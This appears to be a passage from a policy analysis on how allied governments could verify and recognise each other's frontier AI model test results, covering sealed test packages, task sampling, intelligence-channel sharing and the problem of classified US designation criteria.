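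A sealed test set lets B check more without reading the tasks. A puts its 50 tasks in an encrypted package that runs on B's computers, tests a model B supplies, and returns only a score. If B also gets about 18, it has good evidence that A's score did not depend on something peculiar to A's laboratory. A can publish a digital fingerprint of the package (a short code computed from its contents) beforehand, so B can later confirm that nobody changed the tasks between the two tests.

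Sealing the tasks also hides their faults, such as the missing files that testers found in the Network's third joint exercise. A and B could both record a failure on an impossible task and wrongly take their agreement as confirmation. They could reduce this risk by letting one or two of B's cleared experts visit A's building to inspect a random sample of the tasks. If five of the 50 tasks were faulty, a random sample of ten would have about a 70 per cent chance of including at least one of them.

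Sealed tests could also help when A will not let the model leave the country. B could send a secure laboratory in A tasks based on the old software in B's hospitals, and staff from both sides would watch the test there. The developer would keep the model, and B would get a result that applies to its own systems. Neither side could be completely sure that the other had not copied something, since whoever controls a computer can usually find a way to read what runs on it. Two governments that already exchange intelligence might accept that risk.

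Finally, A can send B everything through intelligence channels. Britain and Canada have agreed to share sensitive reports through the Five Eyes partnership. The EU's AI Act also allows the Commission to exchange confidential information with foreign regulators if they have an arrangement to protect it. With the full record, B's experts can look for marking errors, judge the elicitation and learn which defences failed. But they usually cannot pass the record on without A's consent, so B's government might know that a model was dangerous but be unable to tell parliament, the developer or its hospitals how it knew.

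### Whether secret criteria rule out recognition

Classified American criteria make it nearly impossible for an ally to rely on an American decision about whether to designate a model. Suppose the United States designates any model that completes at least 20 tasks but keeps that threshold secret, while an ally's own threshold is ten. If a model completes 18 tasks, the ally learns only that the NSA has not designated it, and cannot tell whether it completed two tasks or 19. The developer therefore cannot use the NSA's decision to show the ally whether the model reaches the ally's threshold.

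Secrecy also makes it hard for an ally to judge the work. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) points out that the NSA's director both sets the standard and decides which models meet it, so nobody outside can catch errors. It proposes that government-funded research centres, such as MIT Lincoln Laboratory, act as independent assessors, with the agencies keeping the final decision. It also recommends that NIST publish the criteria for becoming a trusted partner. An outside assessment would take extra time, but an ally could trust a result more if two organisations had checked it. If the criteria were published, the British institute would at least know whether it could apply.

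Those who think secrecy is a manageable problem can point to how much the allies already share. Britain and the United States have had a general agreement on protecting each other's classified information since 1961, and their signals intelligence agencies, GCHQ and the NSA, have worked together under another since 1946. The NSA also designates covered models, and GCHQ includes the National Cyber Security Centre, which helped the AI Security Institute design its hardest tests. The NSA has experience of mutual recognition because it runs the American scheme under the Common Criteria. It could show British experts the benchmarks and threshold without publishing either.

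This reply is convincing for Britain, Canada and Australia, but much less so for the rest of the Network. Six of the ten members are outside the Five Eyes: the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore and South Korea. Some have security agreements with the United States, as Japan has since 2007, but an agreement to protect secrets does not oblige either side to share them. If the Americans shared their criteria only with their closest partners, the other members could not check an American result and would have to take it on trust or ignore it.

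The autumn dispute also shows that secret criteria may not be the main obstacle. Britain already had extensive security agreements with the United States, but the White House still asked developers to keep their models from British testers. The official's stated concern was who should test first, which sharing secrets does not settle. An agreement on access could settle it with very little classified material. The two governments could limit how long an American review may delay British testing, require written reasons for any extension, and name the office that tells the British government when the review has finished.
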